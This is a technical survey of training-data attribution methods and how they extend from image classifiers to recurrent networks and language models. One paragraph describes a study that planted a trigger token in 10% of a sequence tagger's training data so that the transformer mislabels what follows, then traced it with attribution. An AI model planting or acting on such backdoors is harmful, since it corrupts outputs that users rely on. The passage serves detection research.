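# Training-data attribution for recurrent and language models: what carries over from image classifiers

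## What attribution methods estimate, and why image classifiers were the test bed

Training-data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a particular output or loss of a trained model. A neural network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts to lower the loss, which is higher when the network's answer on an example is worse. The final parameters therefore depend on every example in the training set. The query is the test input and output that attribution tries to explain. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled data, trace errors and select training data. Rights holders are also interested, because reliable scores could be a basis for payment.

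In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians studied how much a fitted regression would change if they deleted one data point. Koh and Liang (2017) applied the statisticians' technique to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Most early tests of the methods that followed used small image classifiers.

### The leave-one-out effect

Let the training set hold $n$ examples, let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ at parameters $\theta$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that training on the full set produces. Take out one example $z$, train again, and call the new parameters $\hat\theta_{-z}$. The leave-one-out effect of $z$ on a query $q$ is

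$$\mathrm{LOO}(z,q)=L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta).$$

A positive value means that the query's loss rises without $z$, so $z$ was helping.

Measuring this for every example would take $n+1$ training runs if training were deterministic, but it rarely is, because networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that measuring every example's effect to within a standard deviation $\sigma$ takes about $n/\sigma^2$ runs. For 50,000 examples and $\sigma$ below 0.1, that is millions of runs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, include the randomness in their definition of attribution and ask how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Under this definition, an example can matter a great deal by changing the spread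 of the outputs, even if their average doesn't change.

### The influence function

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Koh and Liang's derivation starts from the average training loss, $R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i L(z_i,\theta)$.

1. Give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best parameters become $\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\,[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)]$. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ cancels the share of $z$ in the average, which amounts to removing it.
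2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$.
3. Expand this around the old parameters, with $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)=0$, dropping the terms of order $\epsilon^2$ leaves $H\Delta+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\approx0$. Here $H=\nabla^2R(\hat\theta)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the training loss.
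4. Solve for the shift: $\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$.
5. Put in $\epsilon=-1/n$ and multiply by the query's gradient:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The rightmost factor, the training gradient, gives the direction in which $z$ pulled the parameters. The inverse curvature converts that pull into a change in the parameters, because the same pull moves them further along a flat direction than along a steep one. The query gradient then converts the parameter change into a change in loss.

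A model with one parameter shows how large the approximation error is. Suppose the loss is $\frac12(\theta-z)^2$ and the data are 1, 2 and 6. The best $\theta$ is the mean of the data, which is 3. Removing the 6 moves it to 1.5, a shift of −1.5, while step 4 estimates the shift as $\frac13(3-6)=-1$. The estimate is $(n-1)/n$ times the true shift, so the error is large for three points and negligible for 50,000.

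The sign of the formula varies between papers. Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, which gives the formula a minus sign, while *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect of removing an example, which gives it a plus sign.

The derivation makes three assumptions. The minimum must be unique, or step 1 does not pick out one set of parameters. The curvature must be positive in every direction (a "positive definite" Hessian), or the inverse in step 4 may not exist or may give the wrong direction. Training must also have reached the minimum, or the gradient that step 3 sets to zero is not zero. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets all three assumptions. Large networks generally meet none of them, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes. They have many equally good solutions, and people stop training early to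 save money or avoid overfitting. The usual fix is to add a small constant $\lambda$, the damping, to the diagonal of the curvature matrix, often after replacing the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature.

How accurate the estimate is after damping depends on what it is compared with. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Koh and Liang found that the estimates for logistic regression closely matched the results of retraining. For a small convolutional network that had not converged, they added damping of 0.01 and still found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimated and actual changes in loss. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it for 30,000 steps from its existing parameters rather than from a new random initialization.

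In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) split the gap between influence estimates and full retraining into five parts. Three dominated in every task they tried, including language modelling: the difference between restarting from the trained parameters and restarting from scratch, the damping, and the lack of convergence. The errors of the linear approximation and the numerical solver were at least ten times smaller for most networks. They conclude that the formula is a fairly accurate approximation of the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what happens when one reweights an example while penalising any departure from the network's current predictions and parameters. That can be enough to find a mislabelled image, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would have done without a particular person's data.

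### TracIn, retraining on subsets, and TRAK

TracIn avoids the minimum altogether by following the training run. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from a single step of gradient descent on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, which changes the parameters by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$. To first order, that step lowers the query's loss by

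$$L(q,\theta_t)-L(q,\theta_{t+1})\approx\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_t)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_t).$$

Adding this up over every step that used $z$ gives the score. Replaying a whole run is impractical, so the working version sums over $K$ saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\,\nabla L(q,\theta_k)\cdot\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

The method doesn't require matrix inversion or convergence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that it does depend on which checkpoints one picks, which may reduce accuracy. Garima and colleagues advise picking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because gradients are tiny once it has flattened.

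TracIn estimates how much training on $z$ lowered the query's loss in the actual run, whereas the leave-one-out effect is how much that loss would change if the model were retrained without $z$. The two differ when the data contain near-copies. If two examples are identical, deleting one may change nothing because the model still trains on the other. The leave-one-out effect of each is then close to zero, even though deleting both would change the loss, while TracIn gives credit to both.

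A third approach accepts retraining but makes each run serve all the examples at once. Feldman and Zhang train many models on random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_K$ of the data and compare those that had $z$ with those that did not:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LOO}}(z,q)=\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,z\notin S_k}L(q,\theta_{S_k})-\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,z\in S_k}L(q,\theta_{S_k}).$$

Feldman and Zhang defined a training example's influence as the change in the probability of a correct answer when that example is included in training. The version for a general loss comes from a survey by Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*. Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 models each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Because each model can be used to estimate every example's influence, the number of training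 runs falls from about $n/\sigma^2$ to about $1/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the estimate.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, replace the difference of means with a regression. For each query they fit one weight per training example, so that the weights of the examples in a subset add up to the output of the model trained on it:

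$$\min_{w}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\sum_{z_i\in S_k}w_i-f(q;S_k)\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Here $f(q;S_k)$ is the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class. The last term pushes most weights to zero. The fits are accurate, but they required training 300,000 CIFAR-10 models on subsets of half the data and 1.5 million on subsets of a tenth. Both subset methods describe the average result of a training procedure over its randomness, rather than one particular network.

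*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is designed to produce similar predictions from a handful of models. It uses the output $f(z;\theta)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. With this choice, the usual classification loss equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, the loss of a logistic regression.

1. Replace $f$ with its linear approximation around the trained parameters. The network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
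2. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix $P$ to shrink it from millions of numbers to a few thousand, $\phi(z)=P^\top\nabla f(z;\theta)$. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.
3. Apply a known closed formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression, in simplified form. With $\Phi$ the matrix whose rows are the projected training gradients, the score of $z_i$ is $\phi(q)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$.
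4. Average over $M$ models, each trained on a random subset.
5. Shrink all scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, an operation written $\mathcal S_\lambda$.

Together these give the vector of scores for all training examples,

$$\tau_{\mathrm{TRAK}}(q)=\mathcal S_\lambda\!\left(\Big[\tfrac1M\sum_m\phi_m(q)^\top(\Phi_m^\top\Phi_m)^{-1}\Phi_m^\top\Big]\Big[\tfrac1M\sum_m Q_m\Big]\right),$$

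where $Q_m$ is a diagonal matrix of the terms $1-p_i$. The family resemblance to the influence function is plain: a query gradient, an inverse matrix in the role of the curvature, and a training gradient. The factor $1-p_i$ plays down examples that the model already classifies with confidence. A positive TRAK score means that the example raises the output $f$, and so lowers the loss.

### The linear datamodeling score

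With several methods aiming at slightly different targets, comparing them takes a common test. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train a model on each. A method's prediction for a subset is the sum of its scores over the examples in that subset. The LDS for a query is the rank correlation $\rho$ between predictions and results:

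$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q;S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(z_i,q)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big).$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the method orders the subsets correctly, near 0 if its order is no better than chance, and −1 if its order is reversed.

In this toy example, a method gives training points A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and −1. Three points form at most three subsets of any one size, so the example relaxes the equal-size rule and adds a fourth subset with a single point. The retrained outputs are invented.

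| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Output after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| A, C | 2 | 3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| B, C | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the squared differences add up to 2. Spearman's formula gives $\rho=1-\frac{6\cdot2}{4(4^2-1)}=0.8$. The correlation is below 1 because of point C. Its score of −1 implied that adding C to A would lower the output, but retraining with C added raised the output from 1.4 to 1.9. Multiplying all three scores by ten would not change the LDS, which depends only on rank order.

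Park and colleagues use 100 subsets of half the data, train five models on each to average out randomness, and take the mean LDS over 2,000 queries. Because each subset leaves out half the data, the LDS tests predictions about large removals. A method can rank random halves of a dataset well and still misjudge the effect of a single example. Summing scores also assumes that examples contribute independently, which near-copies do not.

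### Why CIFAR-10 suited the work

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Every image has the same size and one label, so each example yields exactly one loss and one gradient, and researchers don't have to decide where an example begins or which part of it counts. The loss on one photograph doesn't depend on any other photograph, so removing one takes only its own term out of the training loss. The photographs are not fully independent, however. Ilyas and colleagues used their attribution scores to find significant overlap between the training and test images.

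Training also takes many epochs, or full passes over the images. Garima and colleagues trained for 270 epochs and computed TracIn from the checkpoints at every thirtieth epoch. They assume that each example comes up exactly once between checkpoints, which holds if a checkpoint is saved after every epoch. Even with so many passes, the choice of checkpoint visibly affected the results. The checkpoint from epoch 30 brought out more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from epoch 150 brought out more mislabelled trucks.

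Image classifiers were the test bed mainly because they train quickly. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on half the data using one data-centre GPU, and a machine with eight such GPUs could train 40,000 networks a day. At that speed, one GPU can train the 500 models needed for an LDS test in under two and a half hours.

Another popular test relies on each image having a single label. Garima and colleagues switched the labels of 10% of the images to a wrong class and ranked all images by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the switched labels, compared with less than half for the other methods. The influence function was at a disadvantage because the comparison used only the last layer. A Hessian for the whole network would have taken too much computation. The test also needs labels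 to switch, which running text does not have.

These papers also tested attribution on text, and some of the tasks resembled image classification. Garima and colleagues tried TracIn on encyclopedia abstracts with one of 14 labels each, and Park and colleagues tried TRAK on question-and-answer pairs with a yes-or-no label. Other tests were less like image classification. Bae and colleagues included a language-modelling task, and Park and colleagues also used TRAK to trace facts in mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters.

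### Recurrent networks and language models

A recurrent network reads a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_T$ one step at a time and carries forward a vector $h_t$, the hidden state, as its memory of what it has read. In the simplest version

$$h_t=\tanh(Wh_{t-1}+Ux_t+b),\qquad p_t=\mathrm{softmax}(Vh_t+c).$$

The matrices $W$, $U$ and $V$ and the vectors $b$ and $c$ are the parameters, and the softmax turns a list of numbers into probabilities. The common kinds, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), add learned gates that control how much of the old state survives each step. If the network classifies a whole sequence, for instance a film review as favourable or not, there is one loss at the end, $L=-\log p_T(y)$. If it makes a prediction at every step, the losses add up:

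$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t).$$

In both cases the same $W$ acts at every step, so its gradient is a sum of contributions from all of them.

An autoregressive language model is a network that predicts each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. The probability of a text is the product of these predictions, and the loss is

$$L(x,\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

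No one has to label the training text, because the next token is the label. An LSTM can learn to predict the next token, but most large models today are transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel during training and let each position draw on earlier ones. Like LSTMs, transformers apply the same weights at every position.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, with a sum of 4.38 and a mean of 1.46. Sindlinger and colleagues compare sentences by their summed log-probability, while gradient-based attribution methods usually take the gradient of a document's mean token loss, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). An image with one label has only one loss, so the sum and the mean are equal.

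The algebra is the same for language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) let $z$ stand for a whole sequence and note that the algorithms are the same as for an input-label pair. Checking the result is harder. In a test on text, *LoRIF* (2026) reports 2,550 training runs to measure the leave-one-out effects of 50 sequences, using 50 random seeds and a training set of only 1,024 sequences. Sindlinger and colleagues call such retraining infeasible for large language models.

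So the formulas survive the move to sequences, but five conditions that held for CIFAR-10 change:

- A text has no natural unit. One can remove a document, a fixed-length window, a sentence or a token, and the leave-one-out effect differs accordingly.
- The same weights act at every step or position, which complicates both the gradient and the curvature.
- One example carries many losses, and its gradient mixes tokens that bear on the query with tokens that do not.
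- Large language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so most intervals between checkpoints contain no visit to a given example.
- Retraining costs too much to serve as a routine check.

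## Deciding what counts as a training example in a sequence

Researchers have to choose where to split text and time series into training examples, unlike the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are already separate. Examples split from the same sequence usually depend on each other.

Researchers have scored units of text ranging from whole documents to single tokens. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) defines attribution for language models as scoring documents. Grosse and colleagues scored windows of 512 tokens, and *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) covers whole examples, single sentences and single tokens. The right size depends partly on who will use the scores. A publisher wants a score for each article, whereas an engineer looking for the source of an error may need the exact phrase. Large units can also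 hide which text caused a behavior. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from short French passages inside English documents. A document score would credit that ability to pages that are almost entirely in English.

### Deleting text, masking its loss and hiding it

Once the unit is fixed, there are still several ways to remove it:

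- Deleting a piece takes it out of the text and closes the gap.
- Masking its loss leaves the piece in place for later tokens to draw on, but the model no longer trains to predict it.
- Hiding it masks the loss and also puts a placeholder where the piece was, so later tokens cannot draw on it.

Write $\ell_t$ for the loss on token $t$, and let $B$ be the piece to remove. Masking subtracts the losses in $B$ from the loss on the text. Deletion also changes the context of every later token, so the loss on the text changes by

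$$\Delta L=-\sum_{t\in B}\ell_t+\sum_{t>B}\big(\ell'_t-\ell_t\big),$$

where $\ell'_t$ is the loss on token $t$ when $B$ is missing from its context. An influence function that uses only the gradient of the first sum estimates the effect of masking. For deletion it needs both sums, and therefore another pass through the shortened text. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* takes this route for sentences: it computes an example's influence with and without the sentence, and the difference is the sentence's score.

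The passage "The dam opened in 1936 . It supplies water to farms ." has 12 tokens if each word and full stop counts as one. A model that reads it as one text and predicts every token makes 12 predictions, the first from a start marker.

| Cut | Piece removed | Predictions that remain | If the piece is masked | If the piece is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | "1936" | 11 | All keep their context | 7 lose "1936" from their context |
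| Sentences | "The dam opened in 1936 ." | 6 | "It" still follows a sentence about a dam | All 6 lose the first sentence |
| Chunks of four tokens | "1936 . It supplies" | 8 | "water" still follows "supplies" | "water" now follows "The dam opened in" |

With the chunk deleted, the model trains on "The dam opened in water to farms ." The leave-one-out effect then unintentionally includes the harm from training on a garbled sentence. Cutting at sentence boundaries avoids this but leaves "It" without the noun it referred to.

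Rathi and Radford's experiments suggest how much the choice matters. They trained transformers of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, using classifiers to identify medical content. One set of models had the loss on medical tokens masked, another had the tokens hidden, and a third never saw the medical documents. Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to do this as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through an "unlearning" procedure. The model with masked loss needed 3 times as many, and the one with hidden tokens needed 13 times as many.

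Masking and hiding removed the same loss terms, so the fourfold gap between them comes from whether the medical words stayed in the model's context. When they stay, the model can form useful representations of them without being trained to predict them. These experiments removed a whole subject, though, and the gap for a single passage could be much smaller.

Grosse and colleagues score individual tokens by splitting a sequence's gradient into one term for each position at which the network applies its weights. These scores need careful interpretation because each term carries information from the whole sequence. The activations at a position depend on earlier tokens, and the gradient there depends on later predictions. If a network gathers information at punctuation marks, a comma may get a high score even though deleting it would change little. The scores also appear one token early. When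 the prediction of "George" matters in "President George Washington", the high score appears on "President".

Grosse and colleagues also tried erasing tokens directly. To erase a token as a target, they set its loss to zero. They found no satisfying definition of erasing a token as an input, and settled for setting its embedding, the vector that represents it, to zero. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores a training token by the absolute difference in its log-likelihood between models updated for the query, so the score doesn't show whether the token helped or hurt. Token scores can be combined into a document score, but *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* warns that irrelevant tokens dilute the result.

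### Why neighbouring pieces are not independent

A simple forecasting model predicts each value of a series from the one before it, with loss $(x_t-\theta x_{t-1})^2$. The value $x_5$ then appears twice, as the target in $(x_5-\theta x_4)^2$ and as the input in $(x_6-\theta x_5)^2$, so no term of the loss belongs to $x_5$ alone. If the model uses more past values, each value appears in more terms.

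Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *TimeInf*, score a time point through the overlapping blocks of consecutive values that contain it. If $\mathcal B(z)$ is the set of blocks containing point $z$, the score is the average

$$\mathrm{TimeInf}(z,q)=\frac1{|\mathcal B(z)|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal B(z)}\mathrm{Inf}(b,q),$$

where $\mathrm{Inf}(b,q)$ is the ordinary influence of block $b$ on the query. Deleting the point outright would remove all of these blocks together. With 1,000 blocks of 100 values each, that is a tenth of the training data. Away from the ends of the series every point lies in the same number of blocks, so averaging the block scores ranks points in the same order as adding them up would.

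Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on anomaly detection, mostly with linear models. On five datasets TimeInf had the highest AUC, the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal point. Its AUC was only about 0.02 higher than that of retraining without each point's blocks on the four datasets where retraining finished, but TimeInf was far faster. On one of them it took 21 seconds, while retraining took more than four hours. TimeInf's results on F1, which depends on the chosen threshold, were mixed. On the same dataset it scored 0.25 and retraining scored 0.42, although the comparison let the other methods use the true number of anomalies. Anomaly detection is also an indirect test, because a score can pick out odd points without predicting what removing them would do.

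In a recurrent language model, training examples can depend on each other through the hidden state. Engineers often train such a model on one long stream of text, cut into chunks to keep backpropagation short (truncated backpropagation), and start each chunk from the previous chunk's final hidden state. If $h_c$ is the state after chunk $c$, the loss on that chunk is $L_c(\theta,h_{c-1})$. Deleting chunk $c$ removes this loss and also makes the next chunk start from $h_{c-1}$, so its loss changes from $L_{c+1}(\theta,h_c)$ to $L_{c+1}(\theta,h_{c-1})$. The deletion can also change the losses on later chunks, for as long as the hidden state retains information from chunk $c$.

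In the dam passage, with chunks of four tokens, deleting the second chunk means that the third starts from the state after "in" instead of the state after "supplies". Running the second chunk through the network but masking its loss leaves the later inputs unchanged. A third option, resetting the state to zero after the gap, has yet another effect. If code written for images loads each chunk separately and starts from a zero state, it can compute the gradient of a loss that training never used, without raising an error.

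When a transformer reads each window separately, with no state passed between them, deleting a window has the same effect on training as masking all its losses. Neighbouring windows can repeat the same names and facts, so removing one may leave much of its content in the training set.

Ghosh, Stephenson and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation for Structured Models*, worked out the options for models with an explicit dependence structure. An example is the hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved state $z_t$ produces each observation $x_t$ and depends on the state before it. They distinguish leaving out a whole sequence from leaving out points within one. For points within a sequence there are two schemes:

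- Drop $x_t$ but keep $z_t$. The model still knows that a time step passed, which suits a gap in the middle of a record.
- Drop both. This also removes the links between $z_t$ and its neighbours, so a gap in the middle splits the chain into two unconnected parts.

The schemes agree when the missing points are at the end of a chain, but can differ otherwise. A recurrent network has no exact counterpart to the first scheme, because it computes its hidden state from the input and cannot keep one without the other. A placeholder token comes closest. Resetting the hidden state after the gap resembles the second scheme.

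Ghosh and colleagues estimated the effects with the same first-order approximation that influence functions use. They left out 2, 5 or 10% of 10,000 traffic counts from a Los Angeles freeway, either as scattered points or as one contiguous block. The estimated losses on the missing points were close to those from refitting. They also tested a bidirectional LSTM that labels names in news text, leaving out each of 500 sentences in turn. The estimates were again close, even early in training.

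However, the freeway model had 11 parameters, and in the LSTM only the 99 parameters of the final layer could change, so the recurrent weights stayed fixed. The LSTM test also removed whole sentences, which the model treats as independent. Neither test therefore retrained recurrent weights on a sequence with a gap in it.

### Deleting blocks from a recurrent network

Alaa and van der Schaar (2020), in *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to all the weights of a recurrent network to build intervals around its predictions that contain the true value with a chosen probability. They started from the jackknife, which refits a model repeatedly, leaving out one data point each time, and measures how the predictions vary. Because neighbouring time steps are correlated, they deleted blocks of consecutive time steps instead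 of single ones.

The data can be arranged as a table with $n$ rows, one for each sequence, and $T$ columns, one for each time step. A sequence block is one row. An interval block is $K$ neighbouring columns, which cover the same time steps in every sequence. Alaa and van der Schaar recommend sequence blocks for many short series, such as patients' medical records, and interval blocks for a few long ones, such as financial data.

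Every prediction in the training loss $L(\theta,w)$ has a weight, and deleting a block sets its weights to zero, which turns $w$ into $w'$. The blockwise influence function estimates the new parameters without retraining:

$$\hat\theta(w')\approx\hat\theta(w)-H_w^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(\hat\theta(w),w').$$

The gradient in this formula is the gradient of the loss that remains after the block is deleted. At the original minimum, it equals minus the gradient of the deleted block's loss, so the formula agrees with the one for a single example. Alaa and van der Schaar omit the formula's minus sign, which is correct only if the gradient is that of the deleted block's loss.

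For interval blocks, the algorithm also stitches the remaining parts of each sequence together. This deletes the interval, whereas setting its weights to zero would only mask it. Stitching changes the hidden states at all later steps, so the gradients for those steps would have to be recomputed. To avoid this, the algorithm estimates the inverse curvature from the parts of sequences before the gap, where the hidden states from training are still valid.

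The intervals then take four steps:

1. For each block, estimate the parameters without it.
2. Use them to predict the deleted data, and record the size of the error.
3. For a new sequence, make a prediction with each set of parameters, then add and subtract the matching error.
4. For an error rate $\alpha$, take the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the upper values and the $\alpha$ quantile of the lower ones as the ends of the interval.

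If $K$ is long enough for the data's dependence on their past to fade, the intervals contain the true value with probability at least $1-2\alpha$. The theorem assumes exact retraining, so the guarantee no longer holds when influence functions replace retraining.

The main test used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. Alaa and van der Schaar took 5,833 sequences of up to ten days from patients on antibiotics and trained a small recurrent network to predict the next day's white blood cell count from five measurements. The target coverage was 90%.

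| Method | Coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Blockwise jackknife | 94.4% | 13.18 |
| Network trained to predict quantiles | 83.6% | 8.29 |
| Random dropout of units at prediction time | 49.2% | 3.99 |

Only the blockwise intervals reached the target. They were also the widest, at more than twice the width of the count's normal range of 4 to 10 billion cells per litre.

The coverage figure is weak evidence about attribution. Wide intervals can contain the truth even if the parameter estimates behind them are poor, and Alaa and van der Schaar left the comparison with retrained networks to future work. They also set $K=T$ in every experiment, so they deleted only whole sequences and never tested interval blocks, the part of the method that deals with dependence inside a sequence.

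A later comparison was less favourable to the blockwise method. In *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting*, Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) ran it on LSTMs trained on 2,000 synthetic sequences, again with a target coverage of 90%. Its actual coverage was between 97 and 100%, and its intervals were wider than those of their new method in nine of ten noise settings, once by a factor of six. They had the resources for only one random seed, and left the blockwise method out of their tests on real data because it did not scale.

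### Choosing the query

The output under study needs a definition too. A text classifier has an obvious one, the loss on the label. With a language model, the query can be the next token, a span such as a name or date, or everything the model generated. Grosse and colleagues use the log-probability of a completion $c$ given a prompt $p$:

$$f(\theta)=\log p_\theta(c\mid p)=\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(c_t\mid p,c_1,\dots,c_{t-1}).$$

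The prompt counts as context, and only the completion is scored. Because $f$ is a sum over the completion's tokens, a training example's influence on the completion is the sum of its influences on those tokens. Tokens the model is uncertain about tend to dominate this sum. Suppose a model completes "The first President of the United States was" with "George" at a probability of 0.3 and then "Washington" at 0.98. The derivative of each log-probability with respect to the token's own raw score is one minus the probability, or 0.7 and 0.02, so the query mostly measures influence on "George". In a long answer, most of the uncertainty may be in the phrasing, and the top-ranked documents may then be ones that taught the model a style. For a question about a fact, it makes sense to query only the tokens that state the fact. The full completion is a better query for a refusal or a tone of voice,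 which is spread over the whole answer.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) measures the influence of each training token on each query token. Summing these influences over the query tokens gives the usual score for the whole answer.

*Influence Functions for Sequence Tagging Models* (Jain, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) estimates influence between parts of sentences, using models that label the names of people, places and organisations in text. It predicts how the loss on one name would change if the labels on a segment of a training sentence were removed but the words were kept. For a linear model trained on 1,000 examples, the predicted changes had a correlation of 0.89 with the results of retraining.

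They then planted an artificial token in 10% of the training examples, so that a transformer learned to label whatever followed it as a person. When they queried these errors, the top-ranked training token was always next to a planted one. When they computed influence for whole examples, the top-ranked example contained the planted token only 26.3% of the time. A plain similarity search over segments also found the planted tokens, which suggests that using a unit smaller than the whole example mattered more than the influence formula.

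Explaining a mistake also requires choosing whether to query the wrong answer the model gave or the right answer it missed. Jain and colleagues use the loss on the correct labels, so their scores show which training labels made the correct answer less likely. Querying the wrong answer instead would show which training labels made that particular error more likely. The two rankings are the same when there are only two possible labels, but they can differ for a language model, which chooses among thousands of tokens.

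## Computing gradients through a recurrent network

Gradient-based attribution requires a gradient for each chosen training example and for the query. Because a recurrent network reuses its weights, each gradient is a sum with one term for every use. The terms can differ in size by a factor of a million, which has led some researchers to doubt that the method works on recurrent networks at all.

### The gradient as a sum over steps

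A recurrent network computes $h_t=F(h_{t-1},x_t;W)$, where $W$ contains all the weights that the steps share. To find the gradient, we temporarily treat each step as having its own copy of the weights, $W_1,\dots,W_T$.

1. The loss is then an ordinary function of $T$ separate sets of weights. Call the gradient for one copy the contribution of that step, $c_t=\partial L/\partial W_t$.
2. The copies are in fact equal, so changing $W$ changes all of them at once. By the chain rule, $\frac{dL}{dW}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t$.
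3. The copy $W_t$ affects the loss only through $h_t$. Its contribution is therefore $c_t=\big(\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial W_t}\big)^{\!\top}\lambda_t$, where $\lambda_t=dL/dh_t$ is the backward signal.
4. If the only loss is at the end, the backward signal at step $t$ is $\lambda_t=J_{t+1}^\top J_{t+2}^\top\cdots J_T^\top\lambda_T$, where $J_s=\partial h_s/\partial h_{s-1}$ describes how one hidden state depends on the one before.

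Backpropagation through time computes $\lambda_t$ from the last step to the first, adding up each step's contribution to the gradient. The computation grows with the number of parameters times the number of steps, according to *Frequentist Uncertainty in Recurrent Neural Networks via Blockwise Influence Functions*. In the simple tanh network, $J_s=\mathrm{diag}(1-h_s^2)\,W$, so each step backwards multiplies $\lambda_t$ by the transpose of $W$ again. A language model has a loss at every step, and the loss at step $t$ adds its own term to $\lambda_t$.

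The dot product of a training gradient and a query gradient is then a double sum, $\sum_s\sum_t c_s(z)\cdot c_t(q)$. What the network learned at the last step of a training sequence can therefore affect the first step of the query, because both steps use the same weights. Convolutional image classifiers also reuse weights, at many positions in an image, but they apply them in parallel within a layer. A recurrent network applies its weights one step after another, which produces the long product of Jacobians in step 4.

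### A network with one weight

The smallest recurrent network is $h_t=w\,h_{t-1}+x_t$, with a single number as its hidden state. Let it run for 20 steps, and let the loss have a gradient of 1 with respect to $h_{20}$. The contribution of step $t$ is then

$$c_t=w^{20-t}\,h_{t-1}.$$

Starting from $h_0=1$ with every input equal to $1-w$ keeps the hidden state at exactly 1, which leaves only the power of $w$.

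| Step | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.9$ | $w=1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.031 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.35 | 2.59 |
| 5 | 0.000031 | 0.21 | 4.18 |
| 1 | 0.0000019 | 0.14 | 6.12 |
| Sum of all 20 | 2.00 | 8.78 | 57.3 |
| Share from the last four steps | 94% | 39% | 8% |

With $w=0.5$ the contributions from early steps vanish, with 0.9 they fade, and with 1.1 they grow, so that the first step contributes the most. In a network with a large hidden state, all three can happen at once in different directions of that state. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) analyses both problems and proposes a soft constraint against vanishing gradients and a limit on the gradient's length against exploding ones.

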